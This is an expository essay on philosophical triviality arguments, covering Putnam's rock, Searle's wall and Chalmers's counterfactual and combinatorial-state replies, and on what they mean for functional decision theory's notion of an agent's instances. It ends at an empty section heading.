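# Triviality arguments about physical computation and the location of an agent's instances

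## What it means for a physical system to run a computation

A computation, in the mathematical sense, is an abstract object, such as a program or a table of rules for passing from one state to the next. Laptops, calculators, and perhaps brains are physical objects that run computations. Philosophers call the relation between the physical system and the abstract computation *implementation*, and they have debated since the late 1980s when it holds. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on one natural account of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Arguments for this conclusion are called *triviality arguments* because, if they succeed, we say almost nothing about a system when we call it a computer.

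The dispute began in the philosophy of mind and later reached decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Under some decision theories, an agent should choose as if it determined the output of every process that runs its decision procedure. To follow such a theory, an agent seems to need a fact about which processes those are. If rocks and walls run every procedure, either there is no such fact or it doesn't help the agent choose.

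### A two-state machine and a light switch

A *finite-state automaton* is an abstract machine with finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input. Indiana University's *Mathematical Machines*, a set of lecture notes from 2023, contains an example small enough to carry in the head. The machine reads a string of the letters a and b, one at a time, and keeps track of whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. It has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. Four lines give its whole rule:

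| Present state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Even | a | Odd |
| Even | b | Even |
| Odd | a | Even |
| Odd | b | Odd |

Nothing in the table refers to matter or time. To connect it with a physical object, someone has to supply an *interpretation mapping*, a rule that assigns computational states to physical states. For example, suppose a light switch has a button that flips it at each press. We can map "off" to Even and "on" to Odd, and map a press to the letter a and a second without a press to the letter b. If somebody presses the button, waits a second, and presses again, the switch goes from off to on, stays on, and returns to off. Given the string a, b, a, the automaton goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, and returns to Even. At every step, the state of the switch maps onto the state that the table requires.

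The mapping discards nearly everything about the switch. "Off" covers a vast number of microscopic arrangements, which differ in details such as the spring's temperature or the contact's exact position. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, uses this kind of grouping to define implementation. A physical system implements a computational model if and only if its microscopic states can be grouped into types, and those types mapped to the model's states, in such a way that whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to m1, and the model's rule leads from m1 to m2, the system goes into a physical state that maps to m2. This is the *simple mapping account*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to papers that Putnam wrote in the 1960s.

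The definition is attractive because mathematicians understand structure-preserving maps thoroughly and because, as Curtis-Trudel notes, it fits many kinds of computational model with little adjustment.

The word "some" in the definition causes trouble, because any mapping under which the system matches the automaton counts. Some changes of mapping are harmless. If we swap the labels on the light switch so that "on" stands for Even, all four lines of the table still hold, and the switch merely starts in a different state. A jammed switch is more troubling. It fails under the original mapping, because a press leaves it off when the table requires Odd, but it may still implement the automaton under another mapping, perhaps one based on the slow drift of its temperature.

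The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, its temperature rising from T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, as the even-odd machine does when it reads only a's. We can map T and T+2 to the first state, and T+1 and T+3 to the second. The rock has then gone through first, second, first, second, as the machine would, so by the simple mapping account it has run the machine. Whoever wrote the mapping chose this grouping by pairing what the rock did with what the machine does, and nothing about the rock itself suggested it.

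A rock and a working light switch differ in an obvious way. If someone had pressed the button a minute earlier, the switch would have flipped a minute earlier, whereas the rock warms up in the morning and cools in the evening. The simple mapping account, read literally, depends only on the state changes that actually happen. Many philosophers therefore want a stricter account that also depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances, or on whether one state causes the next.

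What a rock computes matters largely because a theory of mind came to depend on the answer. Functionalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it, holds that something is a thought or a pain because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever that system is made of. In the 1960s Putnam gave the doctrine a computational form. On his view, a creature with a mind has a machine table, much like the four lines above but vastly longer and with outputs added, and its mental states are states in that table. In *The Nature of Mental States*, he proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism rather than a physical-chemical state of its brain. This was attractive because neurons and silicon could both realize the same table, and so the same pains, but the theory now needed an account of what it is to realize a table. Chalmers (1996),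 in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, points out that if implementing any automaton in a certain class is enough for having a mind, and a rock implements every automaton, then the rock has a mind. Putnam later concluded that computational functionalism could not be the foundation for a theory of mind.

### Two decision problems and three theories

Decision theorists came to the question of implementation differently, through puzzles in which an agent's choice is correlated with something the choice does not cause. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million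 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind, and has otherwise left box B empty. She has since gone away. Should the agent take both boxes, or only box B?

The second problem is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Two players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each wants only a high payoff for itself:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
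|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 for each | 0 for the agent, 5 for the copy |
| Agent defects | 5 for the agent, 0 for the copy | 1 for each |

The agent knows that the other player is its perfect duplicate and faces the same situation, so the duplicate follows whatever line of thought the agent follows.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best results, counting only what the act causes. The agent's choice has no effect on what happens in the other room. If the agent thinks the copy will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Defecting is therefore better by p + 1, which is always positive. The agent may well foresee that the copy will also defect, which pushes p towards zero, but defecting is still better. Both players defect and receive 1 each. Under CDT, the agent should take both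 boxes in Newcomb's problem for much the same reason, because the money is either already in place or not, and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had performed. Given that the agent cooperates, its copy certainly cooperates too, and the payoff is 3. Given that the agent defects, the copy certainly defects, and the payoff is 1. So the agent cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only box B, because with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing only $11,000.

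Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent treats its choice as the output of its *decision function*, the mathematical function that maps its situation to its choice, and selects the output that would have the best results. An FDT agent facing its copy reasons that the same function determines both moves. If the function outputs "cooperate", both players get 3, and if it outputs "defect", both get 1, so the agent cooperates. It also takes only box B, since the predictor's forecast depends on the function's output too.

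So EDT and FDT agree on the copy dilemma and Newcomb's problem, but their recommendations differ when a correlation has some other source. Yudkowsky and Soares use a stock example in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and the love of smoking. Learning that one has smoked would be bad news, so under plain EDT the agent should abstain (more elaborate versions avoid this conclusion). Under FDT, an agent who enjoys smoking should smoke, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning and would be there whatever conclusion the agent reached.

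Defenders of CDT usually answer the complaint that their agents end up poorer by saying that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that a theory of rationality isn't at fault when its followers miss such rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays for the choice she foresees, however the agent reached it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Neither argument depends on a theory of implementation. FDT itself seems to depend on one, because its recommendation to cooperate rests on the claim that the player in the other room runs the same function.

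### Implementing a function and depending on it

A physical process that counts as running an agent's decision function is an *instance* of that agent. The copy dilemma stipulates two instances. Outside such stories, the agent would have to find its instances, and it could not find them by looking for things built like itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work, both will show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048.

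If a process seems linked to an agent in this way, we can ask whether it implements the agent's decision function, and whether it would have gone differently if that function had returned a different output. The second question is about *subjunctive dependence*, which FDT uses in place of CDT's causal dependence. When an FDT agent imagines choosing otherwise, it lets everything that subjunctively depends on its decision function change and holds the rest of the world fixed.

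The two questions are easy to confuse, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares use the first to introduce the term. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. But their examples are not limited to such systems. A scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down whatever it displays does no arithmetic, yet she would have written something different if the output had been different. Newcomb's predictor is a similar case, or close to one. They describe her as "not literally implementing the same decision function as the agent", though she has an accurate representation of it in her mind.

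*Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper in defence of FDT, gives a clearer example of how a process can depend on a decision function without implementing it. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He chose the city yesterday, and he is never wrong about where people will be. He might predict her location by running a copy of her reasoning in his head, or by looking her up in an appointment book that lists where she will be on any given day. The book does not deliberate, and nobody would call it a second traveller. But if it is reliable, then according to FDT its entry depends on the output of her decision function. It reads "Damascus" because the function's output is to stay.

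Correlation is not enough for dependence. The same paper describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes. Her choice matches the forecast almost as reliably as in the original problem, but the forecast would have been the same whatever her decision function returned.

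Under FDT, a process should not be able to implement a function without depending on it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* holds that any future version of the theory must treat instances of one function as moving in lock-step, so that if one were to give a certain output on a certain input, all the others would too. This is hard to doubt for two working calculators, but much less plausible when combined with the simple mapping account. Suppose someone produces a mapping under which the warming of the rock matches, step for step, an agent's deliberation ending in "cooperate". On that account the rock is an instance of the agent's function. Yet if the function had returned "defect", the sun would presumably have shone just as it did and the rock would have passed through the same temperatures. The match would have required a different mapping. An agent who takes the rock for an instance and applies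 the lock-step rule therefore ends up supposing that its choice affects the rock's temperature.

One way out is to tighten the account of implementation until it excludes the rock, and keep the rule that all instances change together. The other is to ask about dependence directly, without relying on implementation, which the appointment book example suggests FDT must sometimes do anyway. This second option requires making sense of "if my decision function had returned something else". Logic determines what a function returns on a given input, so the phrase supposes an impossibility, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such suppositions exists, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, though they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that people do reason about such things.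 For example, mathematicians work out what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, without knowing whether it could be false.

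## The first arguments that almost anything computes anything

### Hinckfuss's pail

In 1978, during a discussion at the Australasian Association of Philosophy, Ian Hinckfuss described a pail of water standing in the sun. Little seems to happen in it, but vast numbers of molecules are moving and colliding. Hinckfuss suggested that this activity might, for a moment, match the steps of a program that a human being runs. If so, a functionalist would apparently have to say that the water has a mind for that moment. William Lycan published the example in 1981, and philosophers now call it Hinckfuss's pail.

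On Lycan's reading, the water might go through just the right changes by chance. A functionalist could reply that this is extremely unlikely, or that nothing has a mind unless it keeps its organization for longer than a moment. Shagrir's version of the argument, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, doesn't depend on luck. In his version, the bucket implements a human's functional organization under a suitable categorization of its states. If we may choose the categories after the water has changed, we can make them fit whatever it did, and the functionalist can no longer reply that the match is unlikely.

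The pail, like the rock in the sun, is a problem for functionalism only if implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind. Chalmers calls this assumption the *computational sufficiency thesis*. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, points out that the argument depends on both this thesis and the simple mapping account. Most defenders of computational theories of mind respond by rejecting the simple mapping account, but Schweizer keeps it and rejects the sufficiency thesis.

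Hinckfuss gave no general reason to think that the mapping exists. Ten years later Putnam offered a proof.

### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offers a proof that every ordinary open system realizes (his word for "implements") every abstract finite automaton. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, such as a rock, a pail or a person. Putnam begins with automata that have no inputs or outputs. Each state of such an automaton has exactly one successor, so the starting state determines every later state.

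Putnam relies on two physical premises. One, the *Principle of Noncyclical Behavior*, is that an ordinary system is never in the same total state twice. A total state (Putnam's term is "maximal state") is the system's physical makeup in perfect detail. A rock can return to yesterday's temperature, but not to yesterday's exact arrangement of every particle and field. Putnam's reason is that electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks reaches every ordinary system and keeps changing it. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel, allowing some system to repeat a state, but he accepts the principle for the sake of argument. Even if some systems do repeat, a theorem about every system that doesn't would still be striking.

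The other premise, the *Principle of Physical Continuity*, is that physical fields vary continuously in space, so the fields just inside the rock's surface must be continuous with those just outside it. Putnam uses this premise only to argue that the rock's states cause one another, and the match does not depend on it.

An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, goes through ABABABA over seven steps. The proof that a rock runs this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07 has three parts.

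1. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals, beginning at times t₁ = 12:00, t₂ = 12:01 and so on up to t₇ = 12:06, with t₈ = 12:07 as the end.
2. For each interval, collect every total state that the rock passes through from the beginning of the interval up to, but not including, its end. Call these collections s₁ to s₇. Each is a region in the space of the rock's possible states, and by the noncyclical principle no two regions overlap.
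3. Join the regions with "or". Let the rock be in state *a* whenever it is in s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in s₂ or s₄ or s₆. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

The rock now goes from *a* to *b* and back, minute by minute, as the automaton goes from A to B and back. According to the simple mapping account, the rock has run the automaton. Without the noncyclical principle, the same total state could occur in both s₁ and s₂. It would then belong to both *a* and *b*, and the mapping would assign it both A and B.

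A different grouping of the same seven regions gives a different computation. To get a machine that cycles through three states, from A to B to C and back to A, we map s₁, s₄ and s₇ to A, s₂ and s₅ to B, and s₃ and s₆ to C.

| Interval begins | Region the rock is in | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | C |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | A |
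| 12:04 | s₅ | A | B |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | C |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | A |

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, do the same with eight successive states and the symbols 1 and 0. If alternate states count as 1, the system produces 10101010. If the first four count as 1 and the last four as 0, it produces 11110000. They stress that nothing in the system favours either assignment, so both computations are equally actual. (An automaton without inputs needs at least five states to produce 11110000. If it returned to an earlier state while still printing 1s, it would go on printing 1s forever, so it needs four different states for the 1s and at least one more for the 0s. This makes the mapping no harder to write.)

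The recipe works for any automaton without inputs. We work out on paper which state the automaton is in at each of n steps, cut the time span into n intervals, and assign each region of the rock's history to the state at the corresponding step. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) states that the result holds for every ordinary open system, every such automaton, any number of steps, and any interval that we can divide into that many parts. A rock therefore runs a million steps of any such machine between noon and one second past noon. Hemmo and Shenker note that the system could be as simple as a single particle moving in a bounded region, because we can divide its continuous range of states in infinitely many ways.

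Whoever writes the mapping has to run the automaton first, so nobody could learn the result of a computation by watching the rock. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) illustrates this by starting with a digital counter. The counter shows 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a list pairs each number with the automaton's state at that step. The counter supplies only distinct labels, and a rock that never repeats a state can supply them just as well.

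Besides the match, Putnam claimed that being in state *a* causes the rock to go into state *b*. Suppose a being with unlimited mathematical ability knows only that the rock is in *a* at a certain moment and what the conditions at its boundary are. By continuity, just one of the total states in *a* fits those conditions, so the being could identify it. Given the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later moments, it could then calculate that the rock enters *b*. Chalmers objects that Putnam isn't entitled to use the later boundary conditions, because they are facts about the next interval and don't follow from the rock's present state. The objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine the match, which is all the simple mapping account requires.

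Other critics objected to the states themselves. Some complained that *a* and *b* change their meaning with the time of day. Chalmers answers that this misreads the proof. Putnam uses times to pick out certain total states, but whether the rock is in *a* depends only on which total state it is in. Others complained that *a* is an unnatural jumble. This complaint has some merit, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection. A functionalist would need the line to be objective, since whether something has a mind is presumably not a matter of taste.

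In the preface to the book, Putnam says that organisms do have functional organizations, and that the trouble with functionalism is that "they have too many". The theorem applies to brains as well as rocks. As Shagrir notes, if the theorem is true, a person's brain implements infinitely many functional organizations at once. On a computational theory of mind, that person should then have all possible minds.

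### Inputs, outputs and behaviourism

An automaton without inputs is a poor model of a mind, since people see, hear and answer questions. Putnam accepts that his theorem doesn't carry over directly to automata with inputs and outputs. We may group a rock's internal states as we like, but we can't simply declare that part of the rock is a sense organ. The system has to receive the right kind of input and produce the right kind of output. Putnam therefore argues only that a system with the right pattern of inputs and outputs realizes every automaton that has that pattern.

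Chalmers illustrates what this would mean with two machines. The first prints zero whatever number it receives. The second tests whether the number is prime by exhaustive calculation, but prints only zeros, both during the calculation and at the end, whatever the answer. Suppose the first machine receives the number 7 and then passes through seven regions of states, s₁ to s₇. We can map s₁ to "received 7", s₂ through s₆ to trial divisions by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and s₇ to "7 is prime". The machine prints zeros throughout, as the prime-tester would, so by Putnam's construction it has tested 7 for primality.

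Behaviourists held that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists disagreed because they thought the processes between input and output matter too, so two creatures could behave alike in every circumstance and still differ mentally. If Putnam is right, two such creatures can't differ in functional organization, because each has every organization compatible with its behaviour. He concludes that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

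A functionalist might try to avoid this result by describing inputs and outputs abstractly, by their roles, so that a Martian with strange sense organs could still share our mental states. Shagrir observes that we can then treat inputs and outputs much like internal states, so the rock again counts as sharing our mental states. If the functionalist instead insists on particular physical organs, the rock is excluded only because it lacks them, and its internal organization is still no different from ours.

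The construction has a gap, however, because its mapping covers only the box's response to 7. If someone had entered 9, the prime-tester would have found that 3 divides it, but nothing in the mapping guarantees that the box would have entered a matching state. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* explains that a complete mapping would have to cover a number of possible state sequences that grows exponentially with time and soon exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe. Chalmers made this gap central to his reply, though he also found that a system with a few modest additions can close it.

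### Searle's wall

Searle reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, and repeated it in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He starts from Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine, which writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape. A home computer contains no actual 0s or 1s, only physical states that we treat as 0s and 1s. Almost anything can serve as 0s and 1s in this way. Searle cites the philosopher Ned Block's example of logic gates made from cats, mice and cheese.

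Defenders of computational theories like this flexibility, and compare computers to carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel. Searle thinks the comparison fails. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so it can only be made of materials that can produce that effect. On the textbook definition, a computer only needs states to which we can assign symbols, and we can assign symbols to the states of any object. He concludes that every object is a digital computer under some description. Searle adds that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He says that if the wall is big enough, it is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

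The general claim in the 1990 address is that for any program, there is *some* sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. An ordinary computer running WordStar would make this true of WordStar, even if no wall implemented the program. The wall example needs the stronger version quoted in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, in which *any* sufficiently complex object will do.

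Schweizer notes that Searle asserts the claim about the wall without proving it. Jack Copeland supplied a proof in 1996, and observed that it was essentially an old objection to Bertrand Russell in new notation. Russell had suggested that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that any large enough collection of things has any structure we like, because we can always pick out relations among them that fit. Saying that the world has a certain structure then tells us little more than how many things are in it. Likewise, saying that a wall has the structure of WordStar tells us little more than that it has enough molecules.

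### Whether syntax is part of physics

Searle considered universal realization a symptom of a deeper problem. He argued that syntax is not a physical feature like mass or gravity. A voltage counts as a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1, so computation is always relative to an observer. His earlier Chinese Room argument was meant to show that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding what they mean. He now added that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol.

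He concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result about the wall. He mentions unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali, who proposed to require causal relations among program states, a mechanism that someone can program and control, and a place in the real world. But he thinks none of this helps with the deeper problem, because even if only laptops passed the test, someone would still have had to assign 0s and 1s to their voltages. In The New York Review of Books he is a little more cautious. He says nobody has yet given a clear sense to the question whether brains are *intrinsically* computers, but he doesn't rule out that somebody could.

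Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, rejects part of this. He points out that a property can be missing from physics without depending on observers. The heart pumps blood whether or not anyone regards it as a pump, and a laptop doesn't change what it computes when somebody thinks about it differently. He still accepts that designers must at some point have assigned digits to electronic states, and could equally well have assigned them the other way round. He compares this to currency, where a piece of paper is money because a central bank made it so, and whether the bank did is a historical fact.

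Preston's version seems more defensible to me, but it separates Searle's two arguments. If computing depends on a historical assignment, the wall is not running WordStar, because nobody ever assigned its molecules that role. Computation is then not intrinsic to physics, but it isn't everywhere either. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) still defend a position closer to Searle's. They argue that even when we tie a computation to a definite mechanism in the brain, we have to choose where the system ends, what counts as one of its states and how to interpret those states, and that the physical facts don't settle these choices.

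### How strong the arguments are

The arguments differ in scope and in how much their authors prove:

| Argument | Systems | Computations | Time | Support for the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinckfuss's pail | A pail of water | A human program | A brief moment | A suggestion that it could happen |
| Putnam, without inputs | Every ordinary open system | Every finite automaton without inputs or outputs | Any interval, any number of steps | A proof from physical premises |
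| Putnam, with inputs and outputs | Every system with the right inputs and outputs | Every finite automaton with that pattern | The run that actually occurs | An extension of the same proof |
| Searle's wall | Any big enough wall | Any program | The present moment | An assertion, which Copeland later backed with a proof |

Putnam's theorem for machines without inputs has the strongest reasoning of these arguments, but it concerns the least interesting machines. Searle's claim covers programs that people use, and it is easy to believe because the wall is so internally complex. *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?*, an account of a talk on these arguments, first uses the wall to make the conclusion plausible and then uses Putnam's argument to establish it. Searle needs a big wall because he is looking for a pattern among its many molecules, whereas Putnam needs only a system that never repeats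 a state, because he matches one state of the whole system to one state of the whole machine.

According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the early arguments assume that a computation is a sequence of single, unstructured states and that a mapping has to meet only minimal requirements. The simple mapping account makes both assumptions about finite automata. Together with the noncyclical principle, it implies that every rock runs every inputless automaton, so learning that a rock runs one tells us nothing about the rock. Curtis-Trudel reports that philosophers widely regard the account as untenable.

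Schweizer is an exception. He points out that nobody thinks the simple mapping account threatens electrical engineering, and that no other science treats a single abstract condition as enough to make something a brain or a tectonic plate. He argues that a theory of mind should start from abilities such as learning a language or planning a journey, and a bucket of water has no such abilities to explain. This is a good defence of computational psychology, but it works by reducing the role of implementation, so it doesn't help anyone who needs implementation itself to tell systems apart, such as an FDT agent looking for its instances.

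An account of implementation can exclude the rock only if it restricts how we may group physical states or requires more than a match with the changes that actually occur.

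## Counterfactual and causal requirements

A working light switch would also have responded to presses that never happened, but Putnam's mapping gives a rock no comparable ability. In the mid-1990s, several philosophers tried to include this difference in the definition of implementation. Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, proposed that a system implements a computation when its causes and effects are organized in the same way as the computation's formal states and transitions. Two years later he used this requirement to test Putnam's theorem and found that it excludes the rock but admits systems only slightly more complicated.

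### The transitions that did not happen

Three lamps could be arranged in a ring so that, at each tick, every lamp takes the state its left-hand neighbour had just before. We can write the state of the ring as three digits, with 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one. If the ring starts at 100, it goes to 010, then to 001, then back to 100, so a single light travels round the ring. For now, we can treat the ring as an ordinary finite-state automaton without inputs, and the three-digit strings only as names for its eight states.

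Putnam's recipe gives a mapping under which a rock goes through 100, 010, 001 and so on for as long as we like. Chalmers objects that this reproduces only a *trace* of the automaton, meaning the states it passes through on one run. Under the ring's rule, 110 also leads to 011, but the mapping assigns no physical states to either. We could label some states that the rock never entered as 110 and 011, but we would have no reason to expect a rock in a 110 state to go into a 011 state.

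The simple mapping account covers only what actually happened. If the rock was never in a certain state, it is trivially true that the right state followed every time the rock was in it. Chalmers therefore requires *strong conditionals*: if the system were in state p, it would go into state q, however it had come to be in p. On his revised account, the mapping must assign physical states to every state of the automaton. For every transition from P to Q in the automaton's rule, being in a physical state that maps to P must cause the system to go into one that maps to Q. The *counterfactual requirement* is that the system would also make the right transitions from states and inputs that never occurred.

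Even the rock's actual transitions fail this test. Putnam relied on outside influences to ensure that the rock never repeats a state, but those influences also make its behaviour unreliable. If conditions had been slightly different after 12:01, an outside influence might have knocked the rock out of the region that the mapping requires.

Putnam had anticipated a related complaint, that the rock might have gone into *b* even if it had not been in *a*. David Lewis assesses such claims by looking at the possible worlds most similar to our own, and Putnam replied that this similarity is too vague to help. Chalmers answers that his conditionals don't depend on similarity. They cover all situations in which the system is in *a*, or perhaps most of them, however remote from the actual one. He compares them to the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 because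 of unusual conditions.

### A clock and a dial

Philosophers at the time generally thought that the counterfactual requirement defeated the triviality arguments, as Sprevak recounts in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012). Chalmers had thought so too, until he found a way around the requirement.

Suppose a system contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a series of distinct states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a *dial*, a part with as many settings as we like, which stays wherever someone puts it. Chalmers proves that every system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton, strong conditionals included. For the ring of lamps, four dial settings are enough:

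| Clock reading | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 | Dial at 3 | Dial at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 000 | 111 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 | 000 | 111 |
| 3 | 001 | 101 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | 000 | 111 |

We begin with the actual run, which has the dial at 1 and uses three of the ring's eight states. We then choose an unused state, such as 110, assign it to the first clock reading with the dial at 2, and follow the ring's rule from there. We repeat this until every state has been used, then group the combinations of dial position and clock reading assigned to the same state. For example, 011 stands for "dial at 2, and clock at 2 or 5 or 8 and so on".

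All the strong conditionals now hold. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock read 5, the system would have been in 011, and at the next tick it would have gone into 101, as the rule requires. The same would have happened in a different environment, because the clock and dial are reliable by definition. The last clock reading still leaves a gap, because it has no successor. Chalmers fills it by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he thinks most continuous systems probably contain.

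Clocks and dials are easy to find. Chalmers suggests that marks on a rock could serve as a dial and patterns of radioactive decay might supply a clock. Sprevak notes that we could put a wristwatch inside the system. Putnam's theorem therefore holds in a slightly weaker form.

Chalmers concludes that inputless automata are the wrong machines for describing a mind. Each state of such an automaton has only one possible future, so its whole structure consists of a few paths that end in loops. A wind-up toy could go through the same states as a person, but it couldn't have responded differently if the world had been different. (Tim Maudlin had already questioned in 1989 whether such unrealized possibilities could matter to conscious experience.)

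### Adding inputs

When an automaton has inputs, its next state can depend on which input it receives. The even-odd machine goes from Even to Odd if it receives an a, but stays in Even if it receives a b. A clock goes from reading 1 to reading 2 whichever letter it receives. If reading 1 maps to Even, reading 2 would have to map to both Odd and Even, and no mapping allows that. A clock and a dial are therefore not enough to implement automata with inputs.

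Chalmers found that an *input memory* solves the problem. This is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, perhaps by keeping a list of them. For the even-odd machine, we map the list "a" to Odd, "b" to Even, "aa" to Even, "ab" to Odd, and so on. Whichever letter comes next is added to the list, and the longer list maps to the state that the machine's rule requires. A device that only prints each letter on a roll of paper thus implements the even-odd machine, though it never calculates whether the number of a's is even.

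The even-odd machine has no outputs. To implement an automaton that does, a physical system must also give the right output for every sequence of inputs, including those that never arrive. But adding an input memory and a dial to such a system is enough to give it any internal organization compatible with those outputs. The box that prints zero whatever number it receives becomes a prime-tester when we attach a list and a dial. Likewise, two people with the same behavioural dispositions implement all the same automata if each carries a video camera and a dial. So functionalism still comes close to behaviourism, as Putnam said.

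An obvious response is that the list does nothing, since the box would print zeros without it. Chalmers considers requiring the parts of an implementation to be causally relevant to what the system does. He isn't sure this would work, because the real prime-tester also prints only zeros, so its calculations make no difference to its output either.

He gives a second argument for the same conclusion. By a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same dependence of outputs on inputs implement a common, simpler automaton with that same dependence. If a system's mental properties come from the simplest automaton that produces its behaviour, and any further structure is irrelevant, then systems that behave alike must have the same mental properties. To avoid this result, a functionalist has to reject either that assumption about mental properties or finite-state automata as a basis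 for the mind, and Chalmers chooses to replace the automata.

### States made of separate parts

Each state of a *combinatorial-state automaton* is a list of values, one for each part of the automaton. Its rule determines each part's next value from the whole list and any inputs. The ring of lamps becomes such an automaton once we treat its three digits as the states of three separate lamps. Chalmers requires a physical system that implements this automaton to have a distinct region for each lamp. Whether a region counts as lit or dark may depend only on that region's state.

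To see what this adds, suppose we try the clock-and-dial mapping again with three regions, each with its own clock and dial. We label each region with the matching digit in the table above, so the first region gets the first digit, and so on. With every dial at 1, the regions go through 100, 010 and 001 as they should. Now suppose the first region's dial had been at 3 when the clocks read 3. The whole system's label would still have been 001, so its next state should be 100, with the light passing from the third lamp to the first. But the first region stays dark at every clock reading when its dial is at 3, so the system goes into 000. The mapping fails because the regions don't affect one another.

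With three parts and two values each, the automaton has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and the rule gives a transition from each. Every transition fixes the next value of all three parts, which makes 24 conditionals about individual parts. The run with a single travelling light tests only three of the eight transitions. Meanwhile, the mapping consists of only six groups of physical states, "lit" and "dark" for each region, and every combination of these groups has to behave correctly. The conditionals soon outnumber the groups:

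| Parts with two values each | Groups in the mapping | Transitions | Conditionals about single parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |
| 100 | 200 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³² |

Adding one input with two possible values doubles the numbers in the last two columns. Some rules can be stated with fewer conditionals. In the ring, each lamp depends on only one other, so six conditionals like "if the first lamp is lit, the second will be lit next, whatever the third is doing" cover all 24. Chalmers allows this shorter form when a rule is local.

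An ordinary automaton with eight states also has eight transitions, but we can assign any physical states to its state 110. In a combinatorial-state automaton, 110 has to combine the same "lit" and "dark" groups that appear in the other states, so we can't change the assignment for one state without affecting others.

Chalmers admits that an artificial mapping could still work for an enormous system. Each part would have to record what every part had stored at the previous step. Every combination of the parts' states would then lead to new physical states, which we could label as the rule requires. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. A part that begins with two possible states needs 8 after one step, 512 after two and over 134 million after three. For an automaton complex enough to describe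 a brain, the system would become larger than the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

Chalmers thinks even these systems lack the right causal structure. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't work out what would count as uniform.

### Objections to combinatorial-state automata

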